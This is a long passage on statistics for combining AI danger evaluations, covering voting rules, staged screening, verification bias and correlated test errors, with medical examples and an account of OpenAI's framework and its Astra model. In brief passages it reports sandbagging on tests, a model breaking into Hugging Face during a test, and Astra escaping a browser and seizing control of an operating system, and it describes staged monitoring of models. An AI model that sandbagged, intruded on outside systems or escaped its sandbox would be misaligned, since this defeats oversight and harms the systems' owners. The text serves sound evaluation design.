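The outline is slightly stricter than the earlier definition of efficiency, because it also excludes rules that no single rule beats but that a random choice between two others would beat.

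Most of the billions of rules for longer suites are plainly bad, since they would have a developer deploy a model because it failed one more test. Viswanathan and Varshney show that, for conditionally independent sensors, the best rule never does this. Only 168 of the 65,536 rules for four tests avoid this flaw, and only 7,581 of the rules for five tests do.

Böttcher and colleagues tried the search on the three rapid covid-19 tests from the previous section, made by Abbott, Innova and Siemens. Four rules were unbeaten, not counting the two useless rules that call everyone or no one infected. The table lists the four with the pattern of results that each adds to the one above it. The likelihood ratios follow from the published median error rates.

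| Pattern added | Likelihood ratio | Resulting rule | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens positive | Unlimited | Siemens alone | 68.7% | 0% |
| Abbott and Innova positive, Siemens negative | 5,300 | Siemens, or both of the others | 84.6% | 0.003% |
| Only Abbott positive | 25 | Abbott or Siemens | 92.1% | 0.3% |
| Only Innova positive | 5.4 | Any of the three | 97.5% | 1.3% |

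Only the last of these is a counting rule. The all-failures rule is missing because the Siemens test alone has the same false-positive rate, zero, and is almost twice as sensitive. The majority rule is missing too. For three conditionally independent tests its sensitivity is

Se(1)Se(2) + Se(1)Se(3) + Se(2)Se(3) − 2 × Se(1)Se(2)Se(3)

The first three terms each cover a pair of positive tests. Together they count the case of three positives three times, so the last term subtracts it twice. Here the result is 79.1 percent. The second rule in the table reaches 84.6 percent with the same rate of false positives, because it also accepts a positive Siemens test that neither of the others confirms. In these figures the Siemens test never gives a false positive, so requiring confirmation would miss true cases without preventing any false positives.

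The likelihood ratios in the table fall from row to row because the rows follow the best order for adding patterns to the grounds for halting. Adding a pattern raises sensitivity by the pattern's probability among dangerous models, and raises the rate of false halts by its probability among harmless ones. The pattern's likelihood ratio is therefore the sensitivity gained per unit of false halts. A developer willing to accept only so many false halts does best to start with the patterns that have the highest ratios and work down the list. A rule that halts on a weak pattern but deploys on a stronger one gains less sensitivity per false halt than it could. This result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

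The best rule for five tests can therefore be found without comparing all four billion. It is enough to sort the 32 patterns of passes and failures by likelihood ratio and draw a line somewhere in the list. If all the tests are equally accurate, the likelihood ratio depends only on the number of failures, so drawing the line means setting a threshold on that number. Viswanathan and Varshney accordingly find that a k-of-n rule is the best way to combine decisions from identical sensors.

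A halting rule can only sort patterns of test results into those that halt a model and those that don't, so some error rates are out of reach. A developer who tolerates false halts for 5 percent of harmless models can't get exactly that rate with five fictional tests, because requiring three failures gives 0.9 percent and requiring two gives 8.1 percent. The developer could reach 5 percent by halting every model with three or more failures and a random 57 percent of those with exactly two. Fanshawe and colleagues describe a similar method in medicine, with the drawback that two patients with identical results can receive different diagnoses. A developer would probably struggle to defend deciding releases at random, so the practical choice is to require either two failures or three.

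A bigger weakness is that the ranking depends on error rates known only roughly. The 100 percent specificity of the Siemens test is a median, and its 95 percent confidence interval extends down to 98 percent. At 98 percent, a lone positive on the Siemens test would have a likelihood ratio of only about 3, compared with 26 for one on the Abbott test. The rule of trusting Siemens alone would then no longer be among the unbeaten rules.

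### Unequal tests, unequal votes

Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, turned the ranking by likelihood ratio into a vote. They were working on surveillance, where several detectors each report whether a target is present and a central station has to decide. If the detectors are conditionally independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. In the terms of danger evaluations:

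score = sum of ln(Se / (1 − Sp)) over the failed tests + sum of ln((1 − Se) / Sp) over the passed tests

The developer halts if the score exceeds a threshold, which again depends on the base rate and on how harmful each of the two errors is. Failing one of the fictional tests adds 2.08 to the score, and passing one subtracts 1.50. Tests with lower error rates change the score more.

An invented suite shows how far this can depart from a count. Suppose that one test is a long practical task which a model almost never completes by luck. Its specificity is 0.99, but it is hard enough that many dangerous models don't complete it either, so its sensitivity is only 0.60. The other two are multiple-choice exams with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.70 each. A failure on the practical task has a likelihood ratio of 60 and a pass one of 0.40. For an exam the figures are 2.33 and 0.43. With a base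 rate of 10 percent, the combinations come out like this:

| Practical task | Exams failed | Likelihood ratio | Score | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2 | 327 | 5.8 | 97% |
| Failed | 1 | 60 | 4.1 | 87% |
| Failed | 0 | 11 | 2.4 | 55% |
| Passed | 2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Passed | 1 | 0.40 | −0.9 | 4% |
| Passed | 0 | 0.07 | −2.6 | 0.8% |

A model that fails only the practical task has a 55 percent chance of being dangerous, compared with 20 percent for a model that fails both exams but passes the practical task. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the developer would deploy the first model and halt the second, even though the first is more likely to be dangerous. If the developer also halted models that fail only the practical task, it would catch 5.4 more of every 100 dangerous models and wrongly halt only 0.5 more of every 100 harmless ones.

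In practice, whole-number points can replace the logarithms. Changing the practical task from a pass to a failure raises the score by 5.0, and the same change on an exam raises it by 1.7, so three points for failing the task and one for failing each exam is close enough. Halting at two or more points then means halting when the model fails the practical task or both exams.

Researchers have recently applied the same rule to combine verdicts from AI models that grade other models' answers. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, note that a weighted vote is the best possible rule if the graders are conditionally independent, but they doubt that this holds for graders that share training data and designs. According to *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), equal votes are best when the models are equally accurate,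 as when someone samples the same model repeatedly.

Weighting votes helps more when the graders differ more in accuracy. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compares an upper bound on the error of a weighted vote with the same bound for equal votes. For K independent graders only slightly better than chance, weighting multiplies the bound by roughly exp(−2K × the variance of their accuracies). If five of ten graders are right 55 percent of the time and the other five 65 percent, the variance is 0.0025 and weighting lowers the bound by about 5 percent, which is hardly worth the trouble. Weighting matters more for tests as different as the practical task and the exams.

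Much of this work describes each grader by a single accuracy figure. That is not enough for danger evaluations, where a failure and a pass can differ greatly in how much evidence they provide. Suppose a second test swapped the practical task's figures, giving it a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.60. On a set of models that is half dangerous and half harmless, both tests would be right 79.5 percent of the time. Yet a failure would have a likelihood ratio of 60 on the practical task and only 2.5 on the second test. A pass on the second test would have a likelihood ratio of 0.017, which is strong evidence of safety, while a pass on the practical task is not.

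Developers seldom know the error rates they would need to weight votes accurately. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* describes the same problem with ordinary detectors, and proposes estimating each detector's error rates by comparing it with the combined decision of the rest. Abdelkader and colleagues regard equal votes for unequal sensors as a choice made for simplicity, and note that even a plain count needs statistical information or validation data to set a threshold that meets a target false-alarm rate. Equal votes are also weights, and probably bad ones for tests as different as a multiple-choice exam and a week-long practical task. Rough weights fixed in advance, such as three to one, seem a better guess than equal ones.

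Weighting also can't restore the information that the cut-offs removed. Abdelkader and colleagues stress that Chair and Varshney's rule makes the best use of yes-or-no decisions, and that a station with the original measurements can do better. Sensor networks often send single bits because bandwidth and battery power are scarce, but an AI developer already has every score on file. In principle, the developer could give each score its own likelihood ratio, instead of using the same one for every score above the cut-off. Medical researchers often get such weights from logistic regression, which Fanshawe and colleagues list as a standard method for combining continuous test results, but it needs many cases in which the truth is known.

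### One danger or several

So far all the tests have looked for the same danger. Most developers worry about more than one, and results from tests for different dangers need to be combined differently. If a model fails a test on biological weapons and passes a test on cyberattacks, the pass is almost no evidence against biological danger, because its likelihood ratio for that danger is close to 1. The ratio may be a little below 1, since models that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others, but no number of cyber passes would make up for a convincing biological failure.

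Böttcher and colleagues give a medical parallel in which influenza A and influenza B are both circulating and each has its own test. A person has influenza if either test is positive, and a negative test for B is no reason to doubt a positive test for A. OR is the right rule here because the tests detect different viruses, and it would be right even if neither test ever made a mistake.

This suggests a two-level rule for a suite that covers several dangers. The developer counts or weighs the failures on the tests for each danger to decide whether the model poses that danger, and halts if it finds any one of them.

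Counting failures across the whole suite instead can go badly wrong. Suppose that the developer tests for four dangers (biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and large-scale manipulation, say) with five fictional tests each. A model that has only the biological danger fails four of the five biological tests on average, and 1.5 of the other 15 by false alarm. That is 5.5 failures out of 20, so a majority rule over all 20 tests would halt fewer than one in 1,000 such models. The table compares several rules, assuming that all the tests are conditionally independent:

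| Rule | Harmless models halted | Models with one danger halted |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure among the 20 tests | 88% | 99.99% |
| 2 of 5 within any danger | 29% | 99.5% |
| 3 of 5 within any danger | 3.4% | 94% |
| 5 of all 20 tests | 4.3% | 76% |
| 11 of all 20 tests | Under 0.001% | 0.09% |

"Harmless" now means free of all four dangers. The first figure is the any-failure formula for 20 tests, 1 − 0.9^20. The next two come from raising the specificity within one danger to the fourth power. 1 − 0.919^4 is 29 percent, and 1 − 0.991^4 is 3.4 percent using unrounded specificities. Requiring three failures within one danger does better on both counts than requiring five anywhere in the suite, because concentrated failures are much stronger evidence than scattered ones.

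A suite that tests for more dangers halts more harmless models. The 2-of-5 rule looked reasonable for a single danger, where it halts 8 percent of harmless models, but it halts 29 percent with four dangers and would halt 57 percent with ten. To keep the total at 10 percent with four dangers, the developer needs a specificity of about 0.974 for each danger, which the 3-of-5 rule provides. The developer can also set k separately for each danger. Requiring two failures for biology and three for the other dangers would halt 10.5 percent of harmless models.

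The last column of the table slightly overstates how well the rules work, because it includes models halted for the wrong reason. If a model has the biological danger but sets off only a false alarm about cyberattacks, the developer may strengthen the cyber safeguards and then release it. The sensitivity within each danger, which is 94.2 percent for the 3-of-5 rule, is a safer figure for planning.

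Nuclear reactor safety systems have the same two levels. The *AP1000 Design Control Document*, for one reactor design, lists several conditions that each trigger the emergency safeguards, including low pressure in a steam line, low coolant temperature and high pressure in the containment building. For each condition, two of four measuring channels have to agree, so one broken instrument cannot trigger the safeguards by itself or prevent the other three from triggering them. A normal temperature reading does not cancel an alarming pressure reading. Operators can also trigger the safeguards by hand with either of two controls. A training manual from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, adds that the redundant instruments are electrically isolated and physically separate, which makes one fault less likely to affect several of them.

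Reactor designers know which instruments measure the same thing, but grouping AI evaluations is partly a matter of judgement, and the choice of groups can decide whether a model is halted. If a model fails three of five biological tests, the 3-of-5 rule halts it. If biology and chemistry are then merged into one group of ten tests, and a halt requires failing a majority, the same three failures are no longer enough. The developer should therefore fix the groups, and the number of failures required in each, before seeing any results.

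Grouping is hardest when tests cover different steps of one attack. Making a biological weapon, for example, involves planning, obtaining materials and production. If a model must help with every step to be dangerous, a reliable pass on any one step is evidence against the danger. The developer should then treat the model as dangerous only if it fails the tests for every step, using several tests per step to reduce errors. This holds only if the attacker cannot complete the missing step another way. Someone who already has the materials, or can get help with them from another model, needs help only with the rest. A model that fails the production tests is dangerous in that person's hands, regardless of its results on the other tests.

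## Testing in stages: a quick screen followed by confirmation

A developer can repeat an automated danger evaluation on every new version of a model, but a laboratory study with human participants takes far more money, time and specialists. It makes sense to run the less demanding test first, and the more demanding one only when its result could still change the decision.

A developer who stops testing a model once the remaining results can't change the outcome reaches the same decisions as one who runs every test. Suppose the developer in the fictional case halts only the models that fail both test A and test B. Of 1,000 models, 830 pass test A and don't need test B. The other 170 take test B, and 73 fail it. The same 73 would fail both tests if every model took both, so sensitivity and specificity don't change.

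### How many tests the order saves

Böttcher and colleagues calculate the saving for two tests. Every model takes test A, and A's result determines whether test B follows. With f for the base rate:

probability that test A is positive = f × Se(A) + (1 − f) × (1 − Sp(A)) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17

If the developer halts only when test B confirms a failure on test A, the 17 percent of models that fail test A need test B, and the expected number of tests is 1 + 0.17 = 1.17 per model. If the developer halts at the first failure, the 83 percent that pass test A need test B, and the expected number is 1.83. Without staging, every model would take both tests under either rule.

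Longer suites offer larger savings. With five fictional tests, run one at a time until the remaining results can no longer matter, the averages are:

| Rule | Tests per model |
|---|---|
| All-failures (stop at the first pass) | 1.34 |
| 3 of 5 (stop at the third failure or third pass) | 3.35 |
| Any-failure (stop at the first failure) | 3.81 |

Staged testing saves the least time under the any-failure rule because most models are harmless, and a harmless model has to pass every test before release. A developer short of time therefore has a reason unrelated to safety to prefer the all-failures rule.

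If the tests differ in price, the cheap one should usually go first. Suppose test A costs 1 unit and test B costs 100, with the same error rates as before. Confirming A's positives with B costs an average of 18 units per model, while starting with B costs slightly over 100. Slow tests may be an exception. Böttcher and colleagues note that laboratories may prefer to run them at the same time, since waiting for one result before starting the next adds delay. A developer might likewise start a two-month expert study before the automated results are in.

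### Screening for covid-19 and HIV

Medicine often uses a cheap test as a screen and a better one to confirm its positives. Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, simulated this for covid-19. Their rapid test had a sensitivity of 70 percent and a specificity of 97 percent. For PCR, a laboratory test that detects the virus's genetic material, the figures were 90 and 98 percent. They assumed that the two tests were conditionally independent. Among 100,000 people, 20,000 of them infected, the strategies compare as follows:

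| Strategy | Infections found | Infections missed | False positives | PCR tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid test alone | 14,000 | 6,000 | 2,400 | 0 |
| PCR alone | 18,000 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 100,000 |
| PCR to confirm positives | 12,600 | 7,400 | 48 | 16,400 |
| PCR to recheck negatives | 19,400 | 600 | 3,952 | 83,600 |

Confirming positive rapid tests by PCR nearly eliminates false positives and takes a sixth as many PCR tests as testing everyone by PCR. It also cuts the average wait for a result from 24 hours to 4.4, because most people get their result from the rapid test. But it misses more infections than either test would alone. Of the 7,400 missed infections, 6,000 had a negative rapid test and so were never tested by PCR, which would have detected 5,400 of them. The other 1,400 were positive on the rapid test but negative on PCR.

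Even a confirmed positive can be weak evidence when the base rate is very low. When Pokharel and colleagues lowered the assumed number of infected people to 50 in 100,000, as at a border checkpoint, 32 true positives and 60 false positives remained after the confirmatory test.

HIV programmes use the same design with much better tests. According to *Country adherence to WHO recommendations to improve the quality of HIV diagnosis*, the World Health Organization (WHO) asks that every test in the sequence have a sensitivity of at least 99 percent, and that specificity be at least 98 percent for the first test and at least 99 percent for later ones. WHO also wants at least 99 percent of positive diagnoses to be correct. *Treatment-adjusted prevalence to assess HIV testing programmes* explains that countries where 5 percent or more of adults had HIV could meet this target with two positive tests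 in a row, while others needed three.

The reliability of a positive result depends on the base rate. If 1 percent of those tested have HIV and the tests only just meet WHO's minimum sensitivity and specificity, two positives in a row are correct 98.0 percent of the time and three are correct 99.98 percent of the time, assuming conditional independence. Requiring the third positive lowers sensitivity only from 98 to 97 percent. *Detection of New HIV Cases Under Epidemic Control* reports that WHO now recommends three tests regardless of a country's rate of positive results.

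WHO rejects majority rule for diagnosing HIV. If the first two tests disagree, a negative third result can rule HIV out, but programmes should not use a positive one as a tie-breaker to diagnose it. *Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines* found that many programmes use such tie-breakers despite the risk of false positives.

### Why the screen should be the sensitive test

A later test cannot recover an infection that the screen missed, so the whole procedure can be no more sensitive than the screen. The first HIV test misses at most one infection in 100, while the rapid covid-19 test misses 30 in 100. The usual advice is to start with a highly sensitive test and confirm with a highly specific one. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* (Gass, 2020) repeats this advice for tropical diseases. In its example, the first test has a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity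 of 85 percent, and the second has 80 and 99 percent. Together they have a sensitivity of 76 percent and a specificity of 99.85 percent.

Reversing the order would give the same two figures with fewer tests, because the more specific test flags fewer people. With a base rate of 10 percent, Gass's order sends 230 of every 1,000 people to the second test, and the reverse order sends only 89. Putting the sensitive test first is still sound advice, for practical reasons. The sensitive test is often cheaper, and the second stage is easier to improve, because a developer can give the remaining models repeated trials and expert attention that the models that passed the screen don't get. A sensitive screen is not enough by itself, since most of the missed cases in Gass's example are people whom the second test wrongly clears.

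For a danger evaluation, the simplest way to make a screen more sensitive is to lower its cut-off. Suppose that the fictional developer confirms positives with an expert study whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95, and can choose between two cut-offs for the screen:

| Screen | Dangerous models halted (of 100) | Harmless models halted (of 900) | Expert studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.90 | 76 | 4.5 | 170 |
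| Sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.70 | 90 | 13.5 | 365 |

The lower cut-off catches 14 additional dangerous models, but the developer has to pay for 195 more expert studies and accept nine more false halts. The expert studies clear most of the additional false alarms, so those do no lasting harm.

### OpenAI's scalable evaluations and deep dives

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework follows a similar plan. OpenAI first runs a suite of "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests with preset indicative thresholds, on every model the framework covers. "Deep dives" can follow, and may include attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations. OpenAI says that it now releases models too often to rely on slow methods alone, and that periodic deep dives are meant to validate the automated tests.

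Several of OpenAI's practices should make the screen more sensitive. The company tests a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, at its highest settings and with the best tools available. The framework also covers "sandbagging", where a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use. A model that did this on the automated tests might never reach the experts. One response the framework lists is to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's real ability, which has much the same effect as lowering the cut-off. OpenAI says it wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall", meaning a high positive predictive value and high sensitivity, but the framework gives no figures for either.

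The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. It decides whether the model has reached a capability threshold, using "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The framework names three possible next steps without presenting them as a complete list:

| Automated results | Expressly allowed | Not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
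| At least one crosses its indicative threshold | Find that the model has reached the capability threshold, or order a deep dive | Find that it has not |
| None crosses | Find that the model has not reached the capability threshold and recommend no further action, or order a deep dive | Find that it has |

So neither result determines the verdict on its own. A deep dive is also optional, even when the automated tests suggest that a model may be near the Critical level.

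The rule the framework applies depends on how the group uses this freedom. If the group orders a deep dive after every crossing and acts only when the deep dive confirms the danger, it applies the all-failures rule to the two stages. If it accepts a crossing without a deep dive, the outcome depends on the screen alone. If it also orders deep dives for models with no crossings, and acts on any danger they reveal, it applies the any-failure rule. The framework also doesn't state how many automated tests must cross. It mentions a finding of no danger only for cases where the evaluations did not cross, so a single crossing probably prevents quick clearance, though it doesn't necessarily lead to a halt.

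With holistic judgement, the group can discount a high score if the answers had leaked into the training data, whereas a fixed counting rule would treat it as another failure. But nobody can calculate the sensitivity of a procedure that ends in a judgement, so the formulas describe only the tests that inform the judgement.

The group's finding is also only a recommendation. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can act without the group. The company's board can reverse that decision. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and the framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified them.

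OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework since April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet new legal requirements, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. In August it said it would change the Preparedness Framework, and on September 28 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for new training practices as still in progress. OpenAI used the threshold in the April 2025 version to judge Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level.

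### Astra, August and September 2026

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of internal evaluations. It introduced stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new standard.

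On August 18 OpenAI reported that many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the more secure systems. It had separately paused some frontier training for two weeks because another of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. A large training run for future versions of Astra stayed paused longer, until August 28, when OpenAI restarted it under new security requirements.

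On September 1, after the test on recently disclosed flaws and the expert-led trials, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. During the test, Astra had also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In the trials, besides breaking out of the browser, it had gone from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI also judged the model's new safeguards good enough for release, with the most advanced cyber features limited at first to a small group of testers.

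In the interim, OpenAI followed something close to the any-failure rule, since it acted on signs of danger before confirming them. The "cannot rule out" standard can be stricter than that rule, because the any-failure rule allows deployment when every test is negative, even if the tests are too weak to rule out the danger. Under the framework, OpenAI should be extremely cautious even with models it only forecasts will reach the Critical level, which supports acting early. But OpenAI's response was milder than a full halt, so a false alarm would have done less harm.

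Pausing a model that fails a first test until a second test is done protects against harm during the wait, but not against errors in the second test. In a hypothetical example, a developer tests 1,000 models and pauses the 170 that fail the first test. It then releases the 97 of those that pass the second, including 16 dangerous ones.

The final verdict on Astra came from a screen, then confirmation, then judgement. The published results all indicated danger, so any k-of-n rule would have led to the same verdict, and the case doesn't show what OpenAI would do if experts failed to reproduce an alarming benchmark score. Deciding whether the evidence met the threshold still required judgement, because the threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", while the expert trials that OpenAI described involved a browser and an operating system.

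OpenAI's monitoring of models during training and testing also works in stages. Simple detectors read a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators, which alert staff to the most serious ones. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, so an unresolved alert counts as a positive. The company estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

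The model that broke into Hugging Face was not under this kind of monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, cites OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in explaining that OpenAI had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI had in effect used its estimate as a screen, and it learned from the break-in that it had wrongly cleared a model that needed monitoring.

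### Verification bias

Most mistakes of this kind are never exposed so clearly. Suppose the fictional developer uses test A as a screen and follows up each of its 170 positives with an expert study that never errs. The study finds that 80 of the models are dangerous and 90 are not. Nobody studies the 830 models that passed, so the only dangerous models the developer knows of are the 80 that the screen flagged. The screen's sensitivity appears to be 100 percent, when it is really 80 percent. Statisticians call this distortion verification bias, which arises when a test's result affects which cases get the reference standard.

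The bias could also make the screen worse over time. The screen already misses 20 dangerous models, but the developer has seen 90 false alarms and none of these misses, so raising the cut-off seems to have no downside. The screen would then miss more dangerous models.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describe a hypothetical programme in which doctors follow up some of the negatives too. Of 500 people scanned for cancer, 100 have abnormal scans. Doctors take tissue samples from 75 of these people and find cancer in 50. They also sample 40 of the 400 people with normal scans and find cancer in five. Among the people sampled, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91 percent. But doctors sampled only a tenth of the people with normal scans, so the five cancers they found suggest about 50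 in that whole group. Scaling up the abnormal group in the same way gives about 67 cancers there, and the corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57 percent. The same correction raises specificity from 58 to 91 percent.

The correction depends on very few cases. If the doctors had found two cancers among the 40 instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77 percent. With one it would be 87 percent, and with none 100 percent. Cronin and Vickers conclude that the standard corrections are inadequate when a study finds few false negatives, as is normal with a good screen.

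A screen can miss many cases, as testing for prostate cancer shows. Doctors usually take tissue samples only from men whose blood level of a protein called PSA is above a cut-off. *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship* cites a trial that also took tissue from men with low levels and found cancer in 17 percent of those below 3 nanograms per millilitre.

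An AI developer could do something similar by randomly choosing some of the models that pass the screen and giving them the full expert study. In the fictional case, a tenth of the 830 would be 83 models, two of them dangerous on average. Multiplying that average by ten gives the correct estimate of 20 missed dangerous models. But there is a 12 percent chance that the sample contains no dangerous model, and the screen would then look perfect again. Real developers also have far fewer than 1,000 models. At the same rates, a developer that tested 20 a year could expect two dangerous models a year, and the screen would miss one only every two or three years.

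An uneventful year after release is a weak reference standard for a dangerous ability, because misuse can go unnoticed, or nobody may have tried it yet. Using it to count models as safe can also make the screen look more accurate than it is. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, researchers who check positives against a better reference standard than negatives tend to overestimate both sensitivity and specificity.

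OpenAI's framework does not require a deep dive for a model that crosses no indicative threshold. Its periodic deep dives could reveal how many dangers the automated tests miss, but only if OpenAI includes models that those tests have cleared.

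## When tests fail together, and when their error rates are unknown

A second test improves safety only if it catches dangerous models that the first one misses. Most of the calculations so far assumed conditional independence, which means the second test is as likely to catch a dangerous model that passed the first test as one that failed it. This assumption is risky for AI evaluations because tests for the same danger often share settings, a grader and a few sources of tasks, so whatever hides a danger from one test may hide it from the rest.

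### Two tests that share errors

Each of the formulas for two tests needs one extra term, a covariance. Fanshawe and colleagues trace this approach to a 1985 paper by Vacek. Mathevon, Foucras and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of an intestinal disease in sheep, write the formulas out for both rules:

any-failure sensitivity = 1 − (1 − Se(A)) × (1 − Se(B)) − covSe

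any-failure specificity = Sp(A) × Sp(B) + covSp

all-failures sensitivity = Se(A) × Se(B) + covSe

all-failures specificity = 1 − (1 − Sp(A)) × (1 − Sp(B)) − covSp

The term covSe is the share of dangerous models that both tests miss, minus the share they would both miss if they were independent. The term covSp is the same difference for false alarms among harmless models. Two of the fictional tests, each with a sensitivity of 0.80, would both miss 4 of every 100 dangerous models if they were independent. If they actually both miss 12, covSe is 0.08. Each test still misses 20 of the 100, so its own record would be the same in either case.

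Researchers usually report a correlation instead, because it is easier to compare between tests. To turn a correlation into covSe, multiply it by the square root of Se(A) × (1 − Se(A)) × Se(B) × (1 − Se(B)). For covSp, replace Se with Sp. The square roots are 0.16 and 0.09 for the fictional tests, so a correlation of 0.5 gives covariances of 0.08 and 0.045. With the same correlation among dangerous and harmless models, the two rules perform like this:

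| Correlation | Any-failure sensitivity | Any-failure specificity | All-failures sensitivity | All-failures specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.833 | 0.68 | 0.968 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.855 | 0.72 | 0.945 |
| 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.878 | 0.76 | 0.923 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Positive dependence between tests lowers the sensitivity of the any-failure rule and the specificity of the all-failures rule, which are the strengths a developer would choose each rule for. It also makes each rule's weakness milder. As the correlation rises, both rules behave more like a single test, and at a correlation of 1 they are the same as one.

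Correlation between tests also makes their results weaker evidence. If 10 percent of models are dangerous, a model that fails two independent tests has an 88 percent chance of being dangerous, but with a correlation of 0.5 the chance is only 59 percent. A model that passes both tests has a 1.5 percent chance of being dangerous with that correlation, compared with 0.5 percent if the tests are independent.

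Covariance can also be negative, which helps the any-failure rule. If each test caught every dangerous model that the other missed, covSe would be −0.04 and the any-failure rule would catch every dangerous model. A developer choosing a second test should therefore consider which dangerous models the first one misses, as well as the second test's own accuracy.

### Limits that hold under any dependence

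The two rough limits given earlier for pairs of tests belong to a larger set, the Boole–Fréchet inequalities, which Böttcher and colleagues give for any number of tests. With Σ for the sum over all n tests, they are:

| | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Any-failure sensitivity | The highest single Se | ΣSe, or 1 if that is lower |
| Any-failure specificity | ΣSp − (n − 1), or 0 if that is higher | The lowest single Sp |
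| All-failures sensitivity | ΣSe − (n − 1), or 0 if that is higher | The lowest single Se |
| All-failures specificity | The highest single Sp | ΣSp, or 1 if that is lower |

For five fictional tests, the sensitivity of the any-failure rule is between 0.80 and 1. The independence formula gave 0.9997, but the whole improvement over a single test's 0.80 depends on assuming that the tests' misses are independent. Adding more tests of the same quality would not raise the guaranteed minimum of 0.80.

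Böttcher and colleagues also give limits for the majority rule, but for five fictional tests they allow any sensitivity from 0 to 1. A simple count does better. Each test misses 20 percent of dangerous models, so five tests make an average of one miss per dangerous model. The 3-of-5 rule lets a dangerous model through only if at least three tests miss it. If the average is one miss per model, at most a third of the models can have three. The same reasoning works for false alarms, which average 0.5 per harmless model, and for every other k-of-5 rule:

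| Failures needed | Dangers missed if independent | Dangers missed at worst | Harmless models halted if independent | Harmless models halted at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.03% | 20% | 41% | 50% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.7% | 25% | 8.1% | 25% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 33% | 0.9% | 17% |
| 4 of 5 | 26% | 50% | 0.05% | 12.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 67% | 100% | 0.001% | 10% |

A single test misses 20 percent of dangerous models and halts 10 percent of harmless ones. In the worst case, the 3-of-5 rule does worse on both measures. That would require an unusual pattern, in which a third of the dangerous models each escape exactly three tests and the rest escape none.

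### How strongly medical tests depend on each other

The repeated stool test for bowel cancer, which an earlier section used to show what happens to predictive values, also shows how far an assumption of independence can be off. Fanshawe and colleagues first predicted the accuracy of two tests under the any-failure rule from the first test's results alone, trying several correlations. They then compared the predictions with what happened:

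| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted, independent | 0.990 | 0.811 |
| Predicted, correlation 0.25 | 0.968 | 0.834 |
| Predicted, correlation 0.5 | 0.945 | 0.856 |
| Predicted, correlation 0.75 | 0.922 | 0.878 |
| Observed | 0.900 | 0.864 |

The evidence that the false alarms overlap is strong. If they were independent, there would have been about 245 false positives, but there were 177, and the observed correlation was 0.48. The evidence about misses is much weaker because only ten patients had cancer. The correlation among those patients was 0.67, but it depends on the one patient whom both tests missed. If the second test had caught that patient, the correlation would have been slightly negative and the combined sensitivity would have been 1. The overlap of misses matters most to a developer, but it is harder to measure than the overlap of false alarms when the condition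 is rare.

Böttcher and colleagues measured dependence among nine rapid antibody tests for covid-19. In people who had been infected, two tests were both positive 1.42 times as often, on average, as independence would imply. For two tests with a sensitivity of 0.60 each, this dependence would lower the any-failure sensitivity from 0.84 to 0.69. In uninfected people, the corresponding factor for two negatives was 0.99. This is weak evidence of independence, because each test had a specificity of at least 0.95, so the factor could not have risen much above 1 even if the tests had shared every false alarm.

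### One flaw that defeats the whole suite

A correlation describes two tests at a time. In a longer suite, it matters a lot whether the tests' errors overlap because of many small similarities or because of one flaw that makes all the tests err together, which engineers call a common-cause error.

Suppose that one dangerous model in ten defeats the whole suite, perhaps because it needs a software tool that the developer never supplied. Each test still has an overall sensitivity of 0.80, so it catches 89 percent of the other dangerous models, and among those the tests are independent. Under the any-failure rule, the suite then misses:

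| Number of tests | If all tests are independent | With the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
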